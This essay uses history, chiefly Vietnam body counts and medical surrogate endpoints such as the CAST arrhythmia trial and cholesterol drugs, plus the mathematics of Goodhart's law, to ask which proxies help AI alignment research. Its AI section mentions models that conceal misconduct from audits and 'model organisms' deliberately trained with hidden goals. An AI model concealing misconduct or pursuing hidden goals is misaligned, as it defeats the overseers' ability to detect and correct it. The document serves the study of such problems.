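# When measurable proxies advance a field and when they divert it: conditions from the history of science, applied to AI alignment

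## Proxies, targets and the question of which proxies help

Researchers often cannot measure what they care about, or cannot reach it with the time and money they have, so they work on something easier. A field's *target* is what it ultimately wants to know or achieve. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity or tractable system that researchers work on instead. In medicine, longer survival is a target and cholesterol level is a proxy for it. A trial that waits to see whether patients on a heart drug live longer takes years, while a blood test takes an afternoon. In AI safety research, the target is safe conduct by advanced AI systems, some of which do not exist yet, and the proxies include test scores and experiments on current models.

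Some proxies have helped a field reach its target, while others have diverted researchers from it for years. Why they differed is partly a historical question, and it matters in practice for AI safety, where almost all work relies on proxies.

The standard warning about proxies is a joke about a drunk man who searches for his keys under a streetlight. He tells a policeman that he dropped them in the park but is looking here because this is where the light is. The story was in print by the 1920s, and the habit it describes is now called the streetlight effect. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the theory of method with *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he complained that much effort in the behavioural sciences is wasted in this way. He told it again in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980).

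### The body count

The McNamara fallacy is the error of judging an undertaking only by what can be counted and treating everything else as unimportant. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The usual example comes from the Vietnam War, when American forces reported the enemy body count as a sign that they were winning.

In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition in Vietnam. Commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which enemy soldiers died faster than the enemy could replace them. Body counts were the primary measure of progress for the next two years, according to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military has assessed its operations. The counts were unreliable. Some units could not confirm their kills, some included civilians, and some inflated the numbers to please headquarters. A veteran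 recalls in The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan* that "we might count the same guy five times."

Historians have since qualified this account. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, calls it an inaccurate simplification to say that the Army measured itself by body counts alone. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, which relies heavily on Daddis's work, says the American command received over 180 metrics. One was the Hamlet Evaluation System, a monthly survey of more than 11,000 hamlets that analysts reduced to a single pacification score. Askonas also doubts that headquarters had the total of enemy dead badly wrong. The largest share of the counted deaths came from artillery and bombing, where assessment was more cautious than in infantry patrols, and he thinks the estimates were off by no more than fifteen or twenty per cent. He argues that the command instead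 misjudged how many losses the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could limit them by declining to fight.

Askonas presents this as a defence of the body count against the charge that it was the wrong thing to measure, but it seems at best a partial defence. If he is right, the Americans could not have learned how close they were to winning even from an accurate count, because the count mattered to victory only in relation to the enemy's tolerance of losses, which they had guessed wrongly. Mushen and Schroden reach much the same conclusion from the other direction when they call the count a metric derived from a failed strategic model.

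The body count did a different kind of harm in the field. Officers held a command for six or twelve months, too short to show results in rural construction or political support, and their superiors judged them by numbers they could change in that time, such as the body count. In Operation Speedy Express, a division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, more than fourteen bodies per weapon. Askonas reports that pacification officials were furious that years of work had been undone, and that Ewell received a higher command.

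The number of enemy dead can still be a useful proxy in some wars. Daddis begins his history in Normandy in 1944, where Allied commanders could follow their progress by the number of troops ashore, the territory they held and the number of Germans they had killed or captured. When the advance stalled for three weeks in July, they were reduced to counting hedgerows. But taking ground and killing the enemy did lead to victory there. In Vietnam there was no front line, ground taken meant little, and much of the Vietcong's power came from its political organisation in the villages. As a result, figures like those the army had learned to use in the Second World War were far less informative.

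### Numbers and stand-in systems

The body count was a number that stood for an outcome. Another kind of proxy is a tractable system that researchers study because the one they care about is too hard. Biologists use mice this way, and physicists use simplified theories. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons says he spends most of his time on a theory that he knows cannot describe the real world. He adds that string theorists prove results about universes that curve the opposite way from ours because the mathematics is easier there.

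*In Defense of the Streetlight* (4gravitons, 2019) defends searching under the streetlight on the grounds that scientists build tools, which the joke leaves out. Suppose the man needs night-vision goggles to search the park. He builds them under the lamp, because in the dark he would lose pieces and break lenses. They may well fail in the park, since he has only tested them in the light, and he will then have to adjust them in the dark. But by then he knows how to put a pair of goggles together, so the practice was worth having even if the first pair was useless.

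This is an argument that working on easier problems *can* pay off. The post gives no example of a tool developed that way that later worked on a harder problem, and its author says he is not defending the habit in general, because scientists do sometimes trick themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one.

A numerical proxy fails when it improves but the outcome does not. A stand-in system fails when what people learn from it is false of the real system or useless for dealing with it, and this failure can be partial. A reader commenting on the 4gravitons post points out that universes with the wrong curvature can still be used to answer many local questions, which don't involve the overall shape of spacetime, but are not safe for questions about the cosmos as a whole. The same should hold for mice and AI models. Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on the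 question, and in particular on whether the answer relies on a feature the stand-in lacks.

### Stepping stones and diversions

A proxy is a *stepping stone* if working on it leaves a field better able to reach its target than the same effort spent elsewhere would have. A proxy is a *diversion* if working on it improves the score, or the field's understanding of the proxy, but brings the target no nearer than the alternatives would have.

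A proxy was a stepping stone if working on it brought the field closer to its target than the same effort on the alternative would have, and a diversion otherwise. We can estimate roughly from history how much the proxy helped, but we cannot observe how much the alternative would have helped, because the effort went to the proxy instead.

This has some awkward consequences. A proxy can yield real progress and still have been a diversion, if a neglected approach would have yielded more. Bringing the target only slightly nearer is enough to make a stepping stone if every other approach would have got nowhere. And two people can agree on everything that a line of research has achieved and still disagree about whether it was a diversion, because they have different alternatives in mind. (The drunk in the joke looks foolish partly because we assume he could have searched the park. If the park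 is pitch dark and he has no torch, it is less clear what he ought to be doing.)

History offers only signs of whether a proxy helped. The main one is whether results on the proxy carried over to the target, such as whether a drug that improved a blood test also kept patients alive, or whether a method that worked on a simple system also worked on the hard one. The goggles example suggests looking for methods and skills that carried over, as well as findings. Another sign is how a rival approach, if there was one, fared over the same years. Neither sign is conclusive. Results may carry over from a proxy even though another approach would have been faster, and a proxy from which nothing carries over may have kept a field from a worse mistake. Still, if results repeatedly fail to carry over and the field keeps working on the proxy as before, it is hard to argue that the effort was worthwhile.

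### Prosaic alignment and its proxies

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. Much of it looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. *Prosaic alignment* is the part of the field that studies today's models on the assumption that AGI will resemble them. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* describes this as the assumption that scaling existing techniques far enough will produce AGI, without fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. "Prosaic" refers to how these systems would be built and does not imply that they will be weak.

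The assumption has a practical attraction. Someone with an idea for making AI systems safer can try it on an existing model this week and see what happens. What she sees, however, is always the result on a proxy. The main ones are these:

| Proxy | What researchers do | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and count the acceptable responses | The model's conduct across the whole range of real use |
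| Automated behavioural audits | Use one AI model to put another through many invented situations, and a model to grade the transcripts | How the model would act with real users and real powers, including misconduct that it might conceal |
| Models with known faults ("model organisms of misalignment") | Deliberately train a fault such as a hidden goal into a model, then try to detect or remove it | Models that acquire such a fault without anyone intending it |
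| Weak models supervising strong ones | Train a stronger model on the judgements of a weaker one and see how well it performs | People supervising systems more capable than themselves |
| Measures of explained internals | Break a network's internal activity into simpler parts and measure how much of the activity those parts account for | Understanding a model well enough to know what it is computing and to notice danger |

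Benchmark scores, audit results and measures of explained internals are numerical proxies, while weak supervisors and models with known faults are stand-in systems. In practice, researchers use the two kinds together. A score on a safety benchmark is a proxy for how a current model behaves in use, and that model is a proxy for a later, more capable one. The score is informative about the later model only if both proxies are good, and evidence that the first is good is not evidence that the second is.

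Critics have attacked both links. The essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* disputes the second. It argues that the algorithms inside today's language models need not resemble the way an AGI would think, so an AGI need not share their limitations. The usual reply is that an AGI will probably use many of the same techniques as present systems, and so have many of the same problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes a different complaint, that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, though it allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

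### Four conditions, and a caution about cases

Four conditions might separate proxies that advance a field from those that divert it. The first is that someone has tested whether interventions that improve the proxy also improve the target. Evidence that they do is a *validated link*. A correlation between proxy and target is not enough. People with low cholesterol may live longer, but that does not show that a drug which lowers cholesterol will lengthen anyone's life.

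The second is that people optimised the proxy only so far. Once people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking the goal, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. How they use the measure matters too. An article in Knowledge at Wharton contrasts a police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its cars with managers who use figures to reward and punish, which invites gaming. In Vietnam, the officers who reported the body count were also judged by it.

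The third condition is that *outcome data*, observations of the target made independently of the proxy, arrived and that people acted on them. Having many metrics does not satisfy this condition. The American command had 180, but by Askonas's account nobody knew what to make of them. The last condition is that researchers kept the original question in view. Mushen and Schroden quote a judgement on how this failed in Vietnam, where feeding the assessment process "became a military objective unto itself".

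These conditions are hypotheses. They come from a few cases whose outcomes were known before anyone looked for explanations, which is a weak way to identify causes. After a proxy fails, it is easy to find a link that nobody tested, but people tend to overlook the same gap when a proxy succeeds. The best-remembered cases are probably also unrepresentative, because historians write more about disasters than about proxies that worked uneventfully for decades. Four conditions, each present or absent, make sixteen combinations, which is more than the number of well-documented cases. The conditions are also not independent, because links are usually tested with outcome data.

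Comparing cases within one field helps somewhat. Two drugs for the same disease, reviewed by the same regulators, differ in fewer ways than a drug and a war do, so there are fewer possible explanations for why one proxy held up and the other did not. Some competing explanations always remain. The same army fought in Normandy and Vietnam less than twenty-five years apart, but the enemy, the terrain, the politics and the purpose of the fighting had all changed, as had the usefulness of the count.

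## Testing the link between proxy and target: lessons from medicine

Medical researchers call a proxy a *surrogate endpoint* when they use it in a clinical trial in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as death or a broken hip. They usually do this to save time and money. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, repeats an estimate from 1989 that a trial of a heart attack treatment needs 4,000 patients and five years if the endpoint is death, but only 30 patients and two to four weeks if the endpoint is the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

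A surrogate can stand in for an outcome only if the link between them has been validated, which takes more than a correlation. Suppose hospital records show that people with irregular heartbeats die sooner than others. The irregular beats may be killing them, in which case a drug that stops the beats should save lives. Or a damaged heart muscle may be causing both the beats and the deaths, in which case the drug will correct the heartbeat without repairing the damage. Or both the beats and the drug may be dangerous. The records would look the same in all three cases because none of the patients had taken the drug. To find out which is true, researchers have to give the drug to randomly chosen patients and compare their death rate with that of patients who didn't get it.

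### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Cardiologists ran this experiment in the late 1980s, when the drugs were already in wide use. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) explains the reasoning behind them. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a complete electrical disorder that soon kills the patient unless the heart is shocked. Population studies had linked between 25 and 50 per cent of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these rhythms were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death.

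Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose irregular rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Although nobody had checked whether patients taking the drugs lived longer, doctors came to prescribe them to more than 200,000 Americans a year according to Fleming and DeMets, or 500,000 according to Molenberghs.

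The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who himself promoted the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. The philosopher Bennett Holman describes a conference that the FDA and the drug companies organised to decide whether trials should count deaths or suppressed beats. The chairman had company support, and most of the speakers favoured counting suppressed beats, the cheaper endpoint. The FDA accepted it, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit. Holman blames the companies for manufacturing certainty. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's history is right, so his paper does not independently confirm it. Another philosopher, Jeremy Howick, uses the same case to argue that doctors should not trust reasoning from mechanisms when a randomised trial is possible.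 The two explanations are compatible, because a plausible mechanism makes it easier for interested parties to argue that a test is unnecessary.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. Before randomising anyone, doctors gave each patient one or more of the trial drugs to see whether the extra beats went away. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), this worked in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those 1,727 were then given either the active drug or a placebo. This design was unusually favourable to the drugs, because every patient in the drug arm had already improved on the proxy, extra beats, while taking the drug.

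After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, so the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Irregular rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug arm and 16 in the placebo arm. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5 respectively. Fainting, non-fatal heart attacks and other warning events were about equally common in both arms, so a trial that counted those instead of deaths would have missed the harm. The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial and found that it also raised the risk of death.

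### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. An invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose that irregular heartbeats raise patients' death rate from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Everyone in a trial has irregular beats at the start, and a new drug cuts the share who have them to 20 per cent. We would predict a death rate of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 per cent from the surrogate alone, less than half the untreated rate. But the drug also damages the heart in a way unrelated to irregular beats, adding 5 percentage points to everyone's risk.

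| | Deaths with irregular beats | Deaths without them | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated (all have irregular beats) | 6% | none in this group | 6% |
| Treated, as predicted from the surrogate | 6% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Treated, in fact | 11% | 7% | 7.8% |

The drug suppresses abnormal heartbeats as its makers promised, but it also causes nearly two more deaths per hundred patients. Among patients taking it, abnormal beats still correlate with death: 7 per cent of those whose abnormal beats stopped died, compared with 11 per cent of those whose abnormal beats continued. A doctor who followed only treated patients might well conclude that the drug was working, because the harm shows up only in the comparison with untreated patients. Any hidden harm above 3.2 percentage points would outweigh the benefit.

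Fleming and DeMets collected cases in which a surrogate had misled people, and sorted them by what might have gone wrong. The surrogate may not be on the path by which the disease causes harm. The disease may cause harm by several paths, and the drug may block only the one that passes through the surrogate. The drug may help by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Or the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease, which they thought was the most common explanation. They admitted that matching cases to these explanations was speculative even in hindsight.

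Sodium fluoride is one of their clearer cases. Women with osteoporosis lose bone mass and break bones more often, so a drug that builds bone mass looked promising. In a four-year trial with 202 women, fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 per cent. But the women taking it had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 other fractures, compared with 24. The researchers concluded that fluoride made the bones brittle. It added density without the strength that comes with denser bone in untreated women.

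Relying on a proxy can also lead researchers to reject a treatment that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease catch serious infections because their white blood cells engulf bacteria but fail to kill them. Researchers originally planned to judge interferon-gamma by whether it improved bacterial killing in the laboratory, but before starting they lengthened the trial so they could also count infections. The treatment cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. Under the original plan, they would probably have rejected the drug.

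A single case of a surrogate succeeding or failing does not show how often surrogates mislead. Fleming and DeMets report on 16 large HIV trials that measured both CD4 cell counts (CD4 cells are the immune cells that the virus destroys) and progression to AIDS or death. The drug helped patients in eight of the trials, and CD4 counts improved in seven of those. Counts also improved in six of the eight trials in which the drug did not help. So patients benefited in seven of the 13 trials in which counts improved, barely more than half. CD4 counts fall as the disease advances and are a good guide to how sick a patient is, but in these trials they did not reliably show whether a drug helped. Fleming and DeMets's summary, "A correlate does not a surrogate make," has become a slogan among trial statisticians.

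### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), published in the year of the CAST results, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Trialists normally test the hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference. Under Prentice's definition, a measure counts as a surrogate only if testing that hypothesis on the measure is also a valid test of it on the true outcome. Later papers, including *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000), set this out as four criteria. In these criteria, Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate, T is the true outcome, and f is a probability distribution, so f(T | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate.

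1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the true outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no further information about the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The most important requirement is that the treatment add no information about the outcome once the surrogate is known. In the invented example, 6 per cent of patients with irregular beats die without the drug and 11 per cent die with it. We can therefore predict a patient's risk better if we know whether she took the drug as well as whether her heartbeat is irregular, so irregular beats are not a surrogate for death in a trial of that drug.

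Prentice's example shows how hard the requirement is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers, because waiting for deaths takes many years. For this to be valid, the category "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill. It must also be narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer faces the same risk whether or not she had been screened. These requirements conflict, and there may be no definition that meets both.

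The criteria are also hard to use in practice. They can only be checked in a trial that recorded true outcomes and found an effect on them, and by then nobody needs a surrogate to judge that treatment. Nor can a trial prove that the treatment has no effect beyond its effect on the surrogate, since the trial may have been too small to detect one. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* also mentions a causal problem. Patients whose extra beats vanish on a drug may differ from those whose beats vanish without it, so comparing treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value loses some of the protection that randomising gave.

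A proposal from 1992 replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. If β is the effect on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, then the *proportion explained* is

PE = 1 − β_S / β.

A perfect surrogate leaves no remaining effect, so its PE is 1. But PE isn't really a proportion, because it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In the invented example, the drug raises deaths by 1.8 points overall and by 5 points after adjusting for irregular beats, so PE is 1 − 5/1.8, or minus 178 per cent. Real data also produce values outside the range of a proportion. Buyse and his co-authors calculated a PE of 134 per cent for time to progression as a surrogate for survival in ovarian cancer. For the same surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer, Molenberghs gives an estimate of 51 per cent, with a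 confidence interval from about minus 500 to plus 600 per cent.

### Patients and trials

Most statisticians in this area now start by distinguishing two things that "correlation" can mean. *Individual-level association* means that patients with better values of the surrogate tend to have better outcomes. *Trial-level association* means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome.

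To measure trial-level association, researchers collect many randomised trials that recorded both. Each trial i gives an estimate α_i of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and an estimate β_i of its effect on the outcome. Plotted on a graph, each trial is one point. In the simplest version of the model, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two sets of effects:

R² = cov(α, β)² / (var(α) × var(β)).

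R² ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect exactly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives figures that show how much the two kinds of association can differ.

| Patients | Surrogate | Outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer found in the tissue removed | Survival without recurrence or other set events | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
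| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Survival without recurrence | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | Survival without progression | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, later trials | Survival without progression | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the breast cancer trials that gave drugs before surgery, patients whose cancer had vanished had recurrences and other bad events at 0.44 times the rate of patients with some cancer left. A doctor can reasonably use this to tell a patient how she is likely to fare. But the R² was 0.03, so a company whose drug makes more cancers vanish has learned almost nothing about whether the drug will keep patients well.

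One reason for the gap is that patients with milder disease do better on both measures whatever the drug does. Another is that doctors act on the surrogate. If cancer remains after the first round of drugs, they may give a more aggressive second round, and if that works, patients on the worse first drug catch up. The trial-level association can then disappear even though the surrogate is on the causal path. Something similar may explain why the association weakened in colorectal cancer. Progression, once a good guide to survival, became a worse one as patients gained more options for treatment after it.

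A high trial-level R² is much better evidence than a correlation across patients, and a surrogate that has one can shorten trials by years. In HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about thirteen years for 20 per cent of patients to die, but only six for 20 per cent to have died or had a recurrence. Trial-level R² can also show that a surrogate is unreliable when it seems too obvious to need testing. In 2000, Buyse and his co-authors used data from a trial for macular degeneration, an eye disease, to test whether the change in a patient's sight at six months could stand in for the change at twelve. Both were the same measurement on the same patients, but when they treated each hospital as a small trial, they found an R² of 0.69 and concluded that the six-month change was not reliable enough.

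A high R² still doesn't show that a drug helps. Suppose ten drugs like the one in the invented example suppress irregular beats to different degrees but all add the same 5 points of harm. The change in the death rate is then 5 − 4x points, where x is the fall in the share of patients with irregular beats. Ten large trials of these drugs would lie on a straight line and give an R² of 1, but even a drug that abolished irregular beats would raise the death rate by a point. This is why Molenberghs also asks for the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the outcome. For these ten drugs, no possible effect on the heartbeat is large enough to predict a benefit.

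### LDL and HDL cholesterol

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. People with higher LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, while people with higher HDL cholesterol have fewer. Both are well-established predictors of heart disease. Judged by correlation alone, drugs that raise HDL should be as promising as drugs that lower LDL.

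The evidence for lowering cholesterol was poor at first. Fleming and DeMets cite a review of 50 randomised trials in which diets, hormones and various drugs lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 per cent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. In 1994 a Scandinavian trial of the statin simvastatin reported a 25 per cent fall in cholesterol and a 30 per cent fall in total deaths. By 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration had pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each millimole per litre reduction in LDL cholesterol, major vascular events fell by about a fifth and deaths from all causes by 10 per cent.

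The statin trials gave strong evidence that statins save lives, but left open whether they do so by lowering LDL or in some other way. Ezetimibe helped settle this. Statins reduce the amount of cholesterol the liver makes, while ezetimibe reduces the amount the gut absorbs. In the IMPROVE-IT trial, published in 2015, researchers added ezetimibe or a placebo to a statin in 18,144 patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. Over seven years, 32.7 per cent of those on ezetimibe had a major cardiovascular event, against 34.7 per cent on placebo. Deaths did not fall, and the difference in events was small, but it was about what researchers would have expected from the statin trials, given the extra fall in LDL.

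HDL did worse as a proxy in a trial of torcetrapib, a drug that blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, published in 2007, 15,067 high-risk patients took a statin with either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72 per cent. The investigators stopped the trial early. Ninety-three patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on placebo, and cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more frequent on the drug.

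Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so the deaths may have been another case of a hidden harm outweighing a real benefit, and they do not on their own show that HDL is a poor proxy. The stronger evidence is that other drugs raised HDL without torcetrapib's marked effect on blood pressure and still did not help patients. Dalcetrapib, which acts on the same protein, raised HDL by about a third in a trial with nearly 16,000 patients but did not change their rate of cardiovascular events. Two large trials of niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL by a different route, found no benefit when patients took it in addition to a statin.

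Drug developers can roughly treat LDL as a good surrogate and HDL as a bad one, because changes in LDL, unlike changes in HDL, have predicted the benefits of drugs that work in different ways. But LDL can still be misleading when a drug has other effects. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25 per cent, so a regulator who approved it for that reason would have made the same mistake as one who approved it for its effect on HDL. Hormone replacement therapy also lowers cholesterol, but when researchers finally tested it in a randomised trial, it increased heart disease.

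### How regulators grade surrogates

The FDA sorts surrogate endpoints into three grades. A *candidate* surrogate is still being studied for its ability to predict a benefit. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a good argument from biology or studies of patients, but lacks sufficient evidence from trials that improving it improves the outcome. A *validated* surrogate has that evidence. According to *Confirming Hope*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, a validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. A reasonably likely one can support accelerated approval for a serious disease, on condition that the company runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit is not confirmed.

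This seems a sensible compromise, since people with a fatal disease may prefer a drug that will probably help to a long wait for certainty. But it depends on the regulator grading surrogates honestly and on the confirming trials taking place. The regulator counts the absence of cancer at breast surgery, the surrogate with a trial-level R² of 0.03, as reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but clinically defensible. The grade given to amyloid plaque in Alzheimer's disease has been even more controversial.

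Surrogates are now routine in drug approval. The FDA approved 83 cancer drugs between 2009 and 2014, and 55 of the approvals used at least one surrogate, according to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association*. The FDA's public table lists more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but does not indicate how strong the evidence is for each. Independent reviews suggest that it is often weak. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 of the agency's own validation studies for cancer drugs, which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival in only one study. Another review, of surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer, found that most lacked high-strength evidence of an association with how patients fared.

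These reviews do not show that most of the drugs are useless. A surrogate can lack good evidence because researchers tested it and it failed, or because nobody has done the trials, and a single count of "unvalidated" surrogates combines the two. Survival is also a demanding standard in cancer, where patients often go on to other treatments. But once a drug is on the market, the company has little reason to study whether the drug's surrogate predicts anything, because the results could hurt the company but not help it. The Federation suggests that public agencies pay for such studies instead, and that the FDA drop surrogates that fail them.

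### A proxy together with a class of interventions

Prentice thought it impractical to look for a measure that could stand in for an outcome under every treatment. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, he said, but is unlikely to serve in a comparison of cholesterol drugs, which work differently. In his smoking example, two education programmes aim to prevent lung cancer by persuading people to stop smoking, and the number of cigarettes people smoke afterwards is a reasonable way to compare them. It would be absurd to judge a pill that protects the lungs in the same way, since it could prevent thousands of cancers without anyone smoking less. The proxy is worthless for judging the pill even though smoking causes lung cancer in both cases.

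A proxy is therefore valid only for a particular class of interventions, and *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* adds that the outcome and the population must also be specified. Unfavorable results are limited in the same way. CAST tested particular drugs on people who had recently had heart attacks, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in many other heart conditions for which the trial provided no direct evidence.

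It is harder to decide how broad a class of interventions can be. Prentice allowed that evidence from one screening programme might extend to similar ones, but there is no formula for judging similarity. Torcetrapib and dalcetrapib act on the same protein, yet torcetrapib raised the death rate and dalcetrapib did not. A narrower class makes the inference safer but leaves fewer trials to base it on. Researchers usually judge similarity by mechanism. If a new drug changes the surrogate by the same mechanism as drugs that have already passed outcome trials, and shows no sign of other important effects, the earlier evidence probably applies. A drug that works by a new mechanism needs its own outcome trial. The equivalent for AI would be to check a safety score against how deployed models behave, and to check it again when developers find a new way to raise the score.

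## What happens when a proxy is optimised

An outcome trial shows that a proxy works over the range of values that the tested treatments produced. When people then use the proxy to pick the highest-scoring new option, its score can be far outside that range, where the proxy may no longer predict the outcome.

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, saying that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. Most people know it in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a general claim, since drug developers have long targeted LDL cholesterol and it is still a fairly good measure. How far anyone can usefully optimise a proxy depends largely on how its errors are distributed.

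### Selection and error

Suppose that each candidate, which might be a drug or a way of training an AI model, has a true value G and a proxy score M. The score is wrong by some error e, so

M = G + e.

We can't see G, so we pick candidates with high M. In the simplest case, G and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. How good is a candidate that scores 4? Since G and e have the same distribution, each of them supplies half of the score on average, and the expected value of G is 2. If the variances differ, the formula is

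expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

The winner's expected value is therefore only half its score. Looking for higher scores still helps, since a candidate that scores 8 has an expected value of 4, but it means searching through many more candidates. About one candidate in 430 scores above 4, and about one in 130 million scores above 8.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the *benign* case. As selection on M becomes stricter, the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates falls towards zero, so M becomes less useful for choosing between them, but their average G keeps rising. The paper proves that this remains true when G and e are correlated, provided that G varies more than e.

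Optimising a proxy gives worse results when the error has heavier tails than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of G. Suppose half of the candidates are good (G = 1), half are useless (G = 0), and we keep those whose score, G plus error, is at least m. A good candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 to get in, while a useless one needs an error of at least m. Selection works only if errors of at least m are much rarer than errors of at least m − 1.

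The table compares three kinds of error. The normal error has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The exponential error is always at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds a given size falls by a factor of eight with each additional unit. The power-law error is also at least 1, and exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

| Score needed | Good candidates among those kept: normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
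|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 89% | 89% |
| 3 | 87% | 89% | 77% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 89% | 57% |

With a power-law error, an error above 2 is eight times rarer than an error above 1, so a cut-off of 2 excludes most useless candidates. An error above 11 is only slightly rarer than an error above 10, so at a cut-off of 11 being good helps very little, and nearly everyone who passes does so by luck. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 11 makes the selected group much worse, though still no worse than a random sample.

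*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves the same pattern for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average goal stops improving after a certain point. With power-law error, it rises, then falls back to what random choice would have given. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: if ρ is the correlation between M and G, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, this limit is about the top half of candidates. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

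This rule can be far too cautious when the goal also has heavy tails, because a very high score may well come from a very good candidate. In one such case, the rule would have stopped at one candidate in 256, but harm appeared only at about one in four million. To use any of these results, we need to know the tails of both the goal and the error, and we have the least data on extreme values.

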